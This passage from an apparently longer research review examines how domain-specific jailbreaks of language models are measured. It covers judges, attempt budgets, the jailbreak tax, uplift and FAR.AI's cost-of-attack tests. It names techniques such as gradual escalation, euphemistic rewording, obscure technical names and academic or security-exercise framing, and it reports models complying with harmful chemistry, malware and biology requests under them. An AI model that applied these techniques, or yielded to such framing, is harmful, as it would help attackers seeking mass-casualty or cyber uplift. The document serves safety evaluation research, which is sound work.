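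Selecting benchmark requests by how a reference model responded to them can greatly change another model's measured answer rate. Suppose a reference model answers 300 of 1,000 harmful requests in one field, and a second model answers 270 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700, or 34% overall. The second model's rate is 90% if researchers keep only the requests that the reference model answered, and 10% if they keep only those that the reference model refused.

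The studies also count different things:

| Study | Requests kept | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Those on terms that drew a harmful answer from at least one small model | Practical help or acceptance of the harmful aim, including in visible reasoning |
| Hou and colleagues | Those that Qwen2.5-32B refused | A score of 10 out of 10 |
| Li and colleagues | All 320 handwritten requests | Any answer other than a refusal, with quality rated separately |

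Refusal rates can depend heavily on the judge, even within one study. Li and colleagues scored the same jailbroken answers with three judges and got average refusal rates of 41%, 45% and 63%. These average 49.7%, although the paper's abstract gives 39.9%. A difference of 20 points between two benchmarks may therefore come from their use of different judges rather than from the fields they cover.

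### Whether specialist knowledge makes harmful answers more likely

Refusals should be less likely when a model needs specialist knowledge to recognise that a request is harmful. There is no obvious reason why needing specialist knowledge to answer the request should have the same effect.

The malware study has the most direct evidence on whether models are more likely to refuse more specialised requests. Li and colleagues wrote some requests that asked for a general type of malicious program and others that named particular features or vulnerabilities. Models refused 47.5% of the general requests and 66.7% of the detailed ones. The extra detail may have made the malicious purpose more obvious.

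The average quality score was also lower for detailed requests, at 1.24 compared with 1.96, but this doesn't mean that the models found them harder. Refusals score zero, so dividing each average by the share of requests answered gives the quality of the answers alone:

- detailed requests: 1.24 / (1 − 0.667) ≈ 3.7
- rough requests: 1.96 / (1 − 0.475) ≈ 3.7

When the models did answer, the judges rated their answers to both kinds equally highly. The whole difference came from refusals.

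The chemistry results are relevant to the first kind of expertise. When Han and colleagues replaced familiar chemical names with less common scientific ones, models gave more unsafe answers about synthesis. They also found that models split chemical names into fragments of four to six characters, which may make it harder for the models to connect an unusual name with a known danger. The answers also tended to be lower in quality, so a model that misses the danger may also lack the knowledge to give useful help.

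The evidence so far suggests only that obscure terms can weaken refusals, while detailed demands may strengthen them. SOSBench could help test both ideas, since GPT-4.1 rated 56.8% of the benchmark's requests as hard to answer but only 9.8% as hard to understand. However, SOSBench does not break down policy violations by these two ratings. Doing so would show whether models fail more often when harm is difficult to recognise.

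A model can give harmful specialist answers only if it has the relevant knowledge. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of Mixtral 8×7B that had undergone unlearning, a method that tries to remove selected knowledge from a model, in this case hazardous biology and chemistry. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 79.2% to 57.2% in biology but hardly changed in chemistry. For the better-protected models, lack of knowledge seems to explain few of the safe answers. Five models usually claimed to know the relevant science even when they had responded safely, though a model's account of its own knowledge is weak evidence.

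### Whether newer models do better

Some developers have improved on SOSBench. The rate of harmful responses from Anthropic's models, tested without extended reasoning, fell from 42.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 23.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.1. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 38.4% for GPT-4o to 50.3% for GPT-4.1, then fell to 20.4% for GPT-5.

Much of OpenAI's improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which GPT-5 does and GPT-4.1 does not. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in the same month as GPT-4.1, already had a rate of 23.6%. Reasoning also cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 42.7% to 14.1%. Anthropic's models with reasoning switched on did not improve steadily, with rates of 10.6% for Sonnet 4 and 14.5% for Opus 4.1.

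Other developers' newer models did worse. The rate for Alibaba's models rose from 71.9% for Qwen2.5-72B to 83.8% for the later Qwen3-235B. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because reasoning models could write ten times as much, and the judge also read any reasoning they displayed. A model could fail by revealing something harmful in its reasoning even if it then refused, unless the refusal clearly cancelled what came before.

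Larger models were not reliably safer either. Among models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the larger ones were somewhat safer, with rates falling from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. Google's Gemma 3 models showed little improvement with size. In finance, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was slightly easier to jailbreak than the 32-billion-parameter version.

The malware results include an even clearer reversal. Under attack, Meta's older CodeLlama 70B refused 76.9% of requests, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B refused 40.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that developers who add external classifiers may put less effort into training the model itself to refuse. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test the model and its classifiers separately. The newest models in these benchmark studies are GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from late 2025, so the results don't show how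 the strongest models of 2026 behave.

### Generic attacks on specialist requests

A model that refuses direct specialist requests may still answer them under a generic jailbreak. Jiang and colleagues applied Crescendo, the gradual-escalation attack, to four models on a 300-request sample of SOSBench. It raised o4-mini's rate from 25.0% to 94.7% and GPT-4.1's from 46.3% to 92.7%. Every model reached at least 86% in every field, so most of the differences between fields disappeared.

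A domain-specific jailbreak can't improve much on rates this high. Tailoring would matter more against models that resist Crescendo, such as Claude Opus 4.5 in Hung and colleagues' comparison.

Three simpler generic attacks had much less consistent effects. They raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 28% to at least 80%, but o4-mini's rate only moved from 23% to between 19% and 30%. The sample had only 50 requests per field, so the small changes for o4-mini could be due to chance.

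Two of the benchmarks allow a rough comparison between changes of wording and more elaborate attacks. In the malware study, replacing openly malicious words with milder ones was the most successful of the 11 methods, ahead of ciphers, rarely used languages and nested fictional scenes. It cut the average refusal rate to 31.9%. This fits the idea that refusals depend on surface wording, although the method is generic rather than domain-specific.

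In the chemistry study, a domain-specific change, using less familiar scientific names, produced more unsafe answers than AutoDAN, a generic attack that automatically rewrites prompts until they get past refusals. But the study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and it measured the safety of answers as well as refusals. The result doesn't show that technical names would get past a current chemistry classifier.

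### Models fine-tuned for a profession

Hospitals, law firms and banks may use models fine-tuned on material from their field. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the material is harmless, according to earlier research that *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites as its motivation.

Chhabra and colleagues tested five publicly available models based on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured general safety with 100 AdvBench requests, posed both directly and with attacks including GCG, which adds an optimised suffix. For medicine, they used requests from MedSafetyBench (2024). For law and finance, they built their own sets of 201 legal and 142 financial requests by generating requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and filtering them by hand.

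| Model and field | ASR, general requests asked directly | ASR, GCG attack | ASR, requests from its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 31% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 66% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 62% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 36% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 66% | 71.8% |

When asked directly, all five models answered more harmful requests from their own field than general ones, though the two rates were fairly close for Llama 2's finance version. A hospital that tested its model only on AdvBench could therefore miss a serious weakness in medicine. But the original models may have had the same weakness. The figures don't include matching rates from before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much safety declined on either kind of request.

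In the same study, Llama 2's activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests less clearly after medical fine-tuning, and one layer's signal towards refusal was about a quarter weaker. Nearly all of that weakening came from earlier layers. The comparison used general requests, so it suggests that medical training can affect safety outside medicine, although the model still refused all the direct AdvBench requests.

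General and domain safety also seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms. The researchers strengthened each fine-tuned model's refusal signal using the signal from its original model, without any safety examples from the field. The success rate of harmful financial requests to Gemma fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, and that of medical requests to Llama fell from 28.8% to 11.6%. The repair should have worked less well if general and medical refusals depended on entirely separate mechanisms.

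Comparisons between specialised models and unrelated general ones are less informative. Jiang and colleagues tested six specialised models and found rates from 59.3% to 91.5%, within or slightly above the range for general models. ChemDFM, a chemistry model, had its lowest rate in chemistry, and BioMistral, a medical model, had its lowest in medicine. All six did worst in pharmacology, as did most general models.

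XuanYuan, the finance model in the study by Hou and colleagues, answered 34.8% of direct English requests about financial crime, while the general models answered almost none. Attacks had a lower average success rate against XuanYuan than against most of the general models, but this seems to be mostly because it failed to follow one attack, which scrambles the text and has the model restore it. That attack succeeded on only 6.5% of the English crime requests, apparently because XuanYuan unscrambled the text but did not respond to the request it contained. Another attack, PAIR, succeeded on 89.8%. The researchers interpret the low average as a possible benefit of financial training, but these results make that doubtful.

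Fine-tuning for a profession probably can reduce both general and domain-specific safety, but these studies don't establish how often it does or which it reduces more. A convincing test would run the same general and specialist requests on each model before and after fine-tuning. It would also include a model fine-tuned on an unrelated subject, to show whether the field matters or any further training would have the same effect.

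### Limits of fixed test sets

None of these benchmarks samples real requests from malicious users. Hou and colleagues start from real crimes, but a language model wrote the requests, which often spell out the whole plan and its motive. A real fraudster might ask only for the one step he can't work out. Handwritten malware requests lack the patterns of model-written text, but they still reflect what researchers imagined an attacker would want.

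Contamination is harder to detect. Once requests are public, a developer can train a model to refuse them, either deliberately or by collecting them with other web text. The model may then score well without being safer on new requests. The finance and malware sets are openly available, while access to SOSBench's full set is limited to verified researchers to reduce this risk. Comparing a model's scores on a public set and on newly written requests of the same type and severity would give some idea of how much memorisation helps.

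Most of the scores also weight all harmful answers equally, so even in a field with a low rate of harmful answers, a few could help someone cause mass casualties. Jiang and colleagues propose scoring answers by severity in future versions, which would make differences like the one between pharmacology and chemistry much easier to interpret.

Fixed prompt sets are least informative about attackers who adapt. Some of the attacks revise prompts automatically, but Li and colleagues prepared all 3,520 of their prompts in advance, using one language model, and left out several complex methods. Averages over attacks can also understate the danger. XuanYuan's average attack success rate for English financial crimes was 57.5% across three attacks, but an attacker who saw the scrambled-text attack fail could switch to PAIR and succeed about 90% of the time.

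## How success is measured and what a successful answer is worth

Two research teams can test the same jailbreak on the same model and report very different attack success rates, because they judge the answers differently or allow the attacker a different number of attempts. A high rate also doesn't show that the answers were correct or would help anyone cause harm. These problems affect generic jailbreaks too, but they are worse in technical fields, where a wrong answer can convince a non-specialist.

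### Partial answers

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the translated requests with a classifier trained on human preferences, which gave a success rate of 62.7%, compared with 96.0% from the refusal-phrase check and 2.7% from the grading model. But for DeepInception, an attack that uses nested fictional scenes, the classifier was stricter than the grading model, recording no successes where the grading model recorded 37.3%.

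Even when a judge reads the content of an answer, the success rate depends on how much help counts as success. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave 250 harmful prompts to each of seven small open models, using direct requests and four kinds of generic jailbreak. One of the seven, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, also judged the answers, sorting them into harmful, partial, refusing and confused. Obfuscation, which encodes or scrambles the request, succeeded on 218 of 350 requests (62.3%) when the researchers counted both harmful and partial answers, but Phi-4 rated only 25 of the answers (7.1%) fully harmful.

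A partial answer contained some harmful content, but with heavy caveats or missing detail. A developer testing whether refusals hold might reasonably count it, but someone estimating the danger to the public might not. Niloy and Rahaman saw the results before they decided to count partial answers. Phi-4 judged only the first 500 characters of each answer, and they have not yet checked its verdicts against reliable human labels. An early check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm, so even the 62.3% may be too high.

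The same study shows how a trivial mistake can distort a ranking. Its second judge searched for refusal phrases written only with straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. These made up 49 of the roughly 102 successes it recorded against Llama-3.1-8B. As a result, Llama-3.1-8B appeared much more vulnerable than the older Llama-3-8B, with attack success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. With Phi-4 as the judge, the rates were nearly equal, at 18.4% and 17.2%.

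### False successes and missed ones

A judge can count a harmless answer as a success or miss a harmful one. Precision is the share of the judge's recorded successes that people agree are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

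Together, the two measures determine how far a reported rate is from the human one:

reported ASR / ASR by human labels = recall / precision

The classifier labels about 17% more answers as successful than people do. The chat model with the lowest recall labels at most 7% as many as people do, and the one with the highest recall labels between 69% and 80% as many. Choosing a different judge could therefore change the attack success rate by a factor of more than 15 for the same answers.

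Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, both recommend multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false successes but doesn't restore the real ones that the judge missed, so for a judge with a recall of 0.06 the corrected figure would still be far too low. Dividing by recall as well would fix that, provided the researchers have measured recall on similar answers.

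Precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful. Suppose a judge correctly flags 97% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of the answers are harmful, 95% of the answers it flags are actually harmful. If only 2% are harmful, as might happen with a well-protected model, that share falls to 28%. A judge that is reliable on poorly protected models can therefore be unreliable on well-protected ones, even if its error rates stay the same.

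The audit tested four judges on answers from four open models under five attacks, using 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The researchers attribute this to differences between the answers judges are trained on and those that attacks produce. They say that attacks can garble a model's output, models write in different styles, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. If they are right, a judge that performs well on general requests may do worse on chemistry or finance.

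The coin-flip result applies to hard cases, though. To save effort, the researchers collected labels only for answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which nearly any judge can recognise. The judges' accuracy on all answers would be higher, but the flagged answers are the ones that a reported ASR counts as successes.

### Panels of judges

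Researchers sometimes combine several judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacking model pursue five harmful aims against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models scored each answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and directly usable answer). An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least two of the three gave it a score of 4 or higher.

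Four conversations (26.7%) met that standard, and all three judges agreed on each of them. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the ASR. Owiredu-Ashley also mentions rounds in which a single judge would have recorded a wrong result, but the experiment had no human labels, so "wrong" means only that the other two judges disagreed with that judge.

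The sample is too small to support much more than that. With 15 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 52%. Each model also judged its own answers, but the roughly 336 judgements in total were too few to show whether it favoured them. The attacking model refused to attack on three turns, all against Gemini, which may have made Gemini look more resistant than it was.

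In all four successful conversations, the attacker presented the request as academic or professional work. In one, GPT-5.2 refused the plain request but complied after the attacker reframed it as a security exercise. The other three jailbreaks, two of Claude and one of Gemini, succeeded in the first round, so they don't show whether the models would have complied without the framing.

Judges that agree with one another can still share a bias. Hung and colleagues had three language models and human raters assess answers that their Jargon attack obtained, using 20 samples for each target model:

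| Target model | Three model judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85–95% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90–100% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 90% |

The model judges gave fairly similar results and recorded at least as many successes as the human raters on every target. On GPT-5, even the lowest success rate from a model judge was 20 points too high compared with the human ratings. This is a little surprising, because Hung and colleagues had expected judges to miss harmful content in long scholarly answers.

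The researchers responded by extracting the harmful claims from each answer before judging it. For GPT-5, this lowered one judge's figure from 90% to 70%, one sample away from the human result. Their main results use the same step, so those results are probably closer to human judgement than the raw verdicts would have been. They acknowledge that extraction can also make a claim look more harmful by removing the text around it.

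### How many attempts the attacker gets

Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak research often compares attack success rates unfairly, for example by setting a jailbreak that had five attempts against one that had fifty. They liken this to comparing the share of patients alive two years after taking a new drug with the share alive three years after taking the old one.

The settings of the Jargon attack show how large the number of attempts can get. For each harmful request, the system allows three retries, each with two trials, and each trial is a conversation of four rounds. The first two rounds only discuss a research paper, so two are left for the attack. In each attack round, the system tries eight versions of its query and scores all eight answers. The maximum is therefore:

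3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 scored answers per request

The system stops when it succeeds, so easy requests take far fewer. But a budget of 96 can turn a small chance into a near certainty. If each answer has a 3% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

| Scored answers | Example | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single question | 3% |
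| 9 | PAIR, with Hung and colleagues' settings | 24% |
| 12 | Jargon with one version of each query | 31% |
| 96 | Full Jargon attack | 95% |

The budgets are real, although the 3% is hypothetical. PAIR had only three streams of three attempts each in the comparison with Jargon, so extra attempts may explain some of Jargon's large lead. Extra attempts are less of a concern in the comparison with X-Teaming, which could use up to ten strategies of seven turns each.

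An attack should therefore have to succeed more often than repeating the plain request the same number of times. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests, each repeated unchanged 100 times. When the model answered each request once, none of the three judges recorded a success. After 100 answers, at least one had passed for every request under the refusal-phrase check, for 80% under the classifier and for 50% under the grading model. The researchers also read the answers and estimated about 42%, though they describe this check as informal. A jailbreak that succeeded on 50% of requests within 100 attempts might therefore have been no better than repetition on this old and fairly weak model.

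Changing the number of attempts allowed to each attack can even reverse their ranking. On another small model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32%. The researchers then allowed DeepInception five answers instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

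### Why attempts are not independent

The 95% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attempts meet neither condition.

Some requests are much harder than others, so two attacks with the same success rate on one attempt can have very different rates after many. If an attack has a 3% chance per attempt on every request, its attack success rate (ASR) after 96 attempts is about 95%. If it has a 6% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the rest, the average chance per attempt is still 3%, but the ASR after 96 attempts is about 50%.

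Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar when they tested 100 harmful prompts while changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied, but the average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, so reporting only that average would have hidden most of the change.

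Jargon's attempts also depend on one another by design. All eight versions of a query come from the same original and follow the same conversation, so if that conversation has made the model more likely to refuse, all eight may fail together. Later attempts are better than earlier ones because the system reviews its failures between retries and reuses conversations that worked on similar requests. Hung and colleagues also ran the target models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same text. Repeating a prompt unchanged would therefore have gained little, so the variety had to come from the wording.

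On GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded on 93% of requests with the full budget of 96 answers and on 54% with one version of each query, which gave 12 answers. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 93% rate would imply that each had about a 2.7% chance. The success rate over 12 answers would then be only 28%, about half the observed rate. The early attempts evidently produced more than their share of the successes, as one would expect if some requests were easy and others hard.

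More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gives 96 harmless answers to every request, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful. If the errors are independent, the reported ASR will be about 62%, although the true rate is zero. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this problem affects Best-of-N, an attack that keeps sampling answers until the judge flags one as harmful, with up to 10,000 samples per request in the paper's tests. Jargon may have a milder version of the problem, because it keeps the highest-scoring of eight answers, which may be the one the judge overrates most.

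### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still leave it less able to answer well. For example, a model that has to decode a cipher while working through a biology problem may make mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise make. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax:

tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the formal definition of the jailbreak tax to Nikolić and colleagues, who measured it on older models in 2025. The tax ranged from almost nothing for some attacks to more than 90% for PAIR. Domain-specific jailbreaks may also have a high tax because, like PAIR, they depend on rewording. If rewording changes the question slightly, even a good answer may be useless to the attacker.

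Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five biology-focused benchmarks and tested them on newer models, ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, so the researchers could mark the answers automatically. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would do the same.

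On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. In absolute terms, these losses are 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The table shows each model's accuracy without a jailbreak and its average accuracy with one:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6 → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4 → 87.3% | 6% |
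| WMDP (biology) | 82.2 → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9 → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9 → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7 → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning genetic work) | 57.6 → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0 → 73.2% | 25% |

One benchmark, CloningScenarios, accounts for most of Opus 4.6's average loss. On the other four, its average loss is only about 3.5%. The stronger model seems to lose less largely because it can decode ciphers that the weaker one can't.

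Across all models, the tax was larger on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. It averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where thinking before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it hardly helps. But five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. The questions in CloningScenarios are so long that a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (the chunks of text models read), so length may explain the loss there as well as reasoning does.

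Multiple-choice scores also understate the tax, because some guesses will be correct. GPQA's questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If we count only accuracy above that level, Haiku 4.5's loss on GPQA rises from 39% to 64%, while Opus 4.6's rises only from about 6% to 8%.

It is uncertain whether these results apply to domain-specific jailbreaks. Nineteen of the 28 attacks are ciphers, which a model has to decode, unlike professional prose. The attacks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more, even among those without a cipher. But when Hung and colleagues supplied longer research papers, the judge rated the answers as more harmful, so added text may help a model if it is relevant and hinder it if it is not. The attack closest to a professional context set the request in an invented official exercise. It reduced ability by 10% to 14% in the two models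 where it most often got past Anthropic's classifier.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack that searches for text to place before a request. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better made the model's answers less accurate. The attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at maximum effort.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training acted as a research agent on 30 biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. But the agent often failed to keep using the ciphers it was supposed to use, and the researchers had adapted the attacks only roughly, so a more careful attacker might lose less performance.

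Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. They tested only one company's models and assumed that jailbreaks affect answers to harmless and harmful questions in the same way, which nobody has shown. Still, Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite result, so there is little reason to suspect it of exaggerating this one.

### Why technical answers need expert judges

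Most judges don't check whether an answer is true. Nguyen and colleagues' grading model followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, which combine three ratings:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, while s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 5 on both scales scores 1.0, even if every quantity in it is wrong.

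Human raters don't necessarily judge whether an answer would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had instructions to rate how far the model complied, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. This is a sensible way to study refusals, but it is a poor measure of danger in chemistry or cybersecurity, where one wrong step can make the whole answer worthless.

Language models also vary greatly in how well they notice errors. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10, then rate the same answers with mistakes inserted into the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's average rating fell from 8.33 to 3.80, but Llama 2's fell only from 7.88 to 6.76. The ratings measured general quality, not harm, and larger models would probably do better. But a judge like Llama 2 would rate a flawed technical answer nearly as high as a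 correct one.

Domain-specific jailbreaks are especially likely to exploit this weakness because they tend to produce answers in the field's technical language. A layperson reading an answer about chemistry can judge little besides how fluent it is. Earlier research cited in the Coin Flip audit suggests that model judges can also favor completeness and formatting over correctness. The audit also cites evidence that models sometimes give deliberately false answers that sound harmful, which would count as successful attacks despite being useless to the attacker.

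Specialists can catch such errors, ideally by grading answers without knowing which jailbreak produced them. But specialists are expensive, and grading answers to weapons questions in detail creates its own hazards. Harmless questions with known answers, like those Zhu and colleagues used, are a cheaper way to check whether a jailbroken model can still do technical work, but they can't show whether its answer to the harmful request was correct.

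### Attack success and real-world uplift

Even a correct answer may make no difference to what an attacker can do. Uplift is the increase in someone's chance of completing a harmful project because they have the model:

uplift = P(completes the project with the model) − P(completes it without the model)

The second term includes everything else the person could use, such as textbooks, search engines and knowledgeable friends. ASR includes neither term. Nguyen and colleagues say their scores compare answers with a criterion and do not measure the capacity to facilitate harm.

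Suppose one model answers 80% of harmful chemistry requests, but only with material found in any undergraduate textbook. Another answers 5%, including the one problem that most amateurs can't solve. The first model's attack success rate (ASR) is 16 times as high, but the second may well provide more uplift.

How useful a jailbreak is also depends on the attacker's skill. If a project needs ten correct answers and each has an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35%. A trained chemist might notice the wrong answers and ask again, while a novice might not find out until the work failed. The jailbreak could therefore be more useful to the chemist, unless the chemist already knew the answers.

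Researchers could measure uplift more directly in a controlled trial. They would randomly assign some participants a jailbroken model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group completed a safe stand-in for the harmful task. They would also need to account for the time and skill needed to find the jailbreak, since a technique that takes experts weeks to discover is of little use to a novice until someone shares it. None of the jailbreak studies described here ran such a trial.

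### What to report with an attack success rate

Nguyen and colleagues and Gao recommend reporting much of the information below. The last two items matter most for domain-specific jailbreaks.

- What counts as a success, whether that includes partial answers, and whether the rate is a share of requests, answers or conversations.
- Which judge the researchers used, its precision and recall on human-labelled answers from similar attacks and models, and whether it also guided the attack.
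- The maximum number of scored answers per request and the rule for stopping, preferably with success rates at several budgets.
- The success rate for the same requests without a jailbreak, with the same judge and the same number of attempts.
- How the researchers chose the requests, how severe the requests are, and how many there were.
- The exact model, its temperature and other settings, and any classifiers that screened its inputs or outputs.
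- How much the result varies when the researchers repeat the whole experiment.
- How many of the successful answers were technically correct, and who checked them.
- The success rate for a non-technical rewording of the same requests, if the researchers claim that technical language made the difference.

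## Tests and disputes involving deployed models

Unlike experiments on small open models, tests of deployed products also cover the classifiers and other safeguards around a model. Most independent tests from 2026 applied generic attacks to technical requests. The clearest public case of ordinary professional wording getting past a safeguard comes instead from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

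### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the leading models of four companies through the interfaces the companies sell to developers. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of their five fields. Half asked for technical content that is harmful in itself, without giving a purpose, and half stated a harmful aim more plainly. The researchers then assembled 1,500 attacks from their catalogue of building blocks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer, a specialist in attacking models to find their weaknesses, put together the other 500.

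Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Only attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests, and an attack counted as universal in that field if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The screening should reject few good attacks. An attack that works 75% of the time would fail the first round less than 3% of the time, if its successes are independent.

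| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found below about $14,000 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Neither the random attacks nor the expert's were universal in any field against the two stronger models.

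The $58 is the total spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in at least one field, and neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the result when it describes the $58 as the price of an attack that works in every field tested.

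The same post gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, its cheapest field. Timm and colleagues also used a different method, which estimates what an attacker would pay for a single jailbreak. This method includes the cost of confirming that the attack is reliable and discounts jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
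|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

By this method, cyber is the most expensive, not the cheapest, of the four fields in which Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks. Many of its cyber jailbreaks may have been variants of one idea. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than the order of the fields or any of the dollar amounts. The dollar amounts all apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

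The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding an attack that works. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a thousand such attacks work, and the researchers calculated the search cost from that rate. The bound applies only to attacks from this toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they expect to work better against the most robust models.

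### How far the zeros can be trusted

GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay relevant to it and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. Such checks matter more now because, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, OpenAI trains models to engage with a dangerous question but leave out the dangerous part. A search for refusal phrases would count such an answer as a successful jailbreak.

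FAR.AI team members labelled 600 answers by hand to check the judge. The judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology it missed a third of the successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The rate must vary somewhat, because ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of protection than it looks.

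The zeros for the Claude and GPT models are better supported. The team also labelled a random sample of 200 answers from two predecessors of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of the 200 counted as a successful jailbreak after a review of the cases where people and the judge disagreed.

### Technical requests without tailored attacks

FAR.AI deliberately made its attacks generic, rebuilding each technique in its catalogue to work with any request. At least one building block imitates specialist reference material and others claim authority, so some attacks included a professional context. But nobody tailored the attacks to particular fields or models. Many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more fields, which suggests that their success didn't depend on a close match with any one subject.

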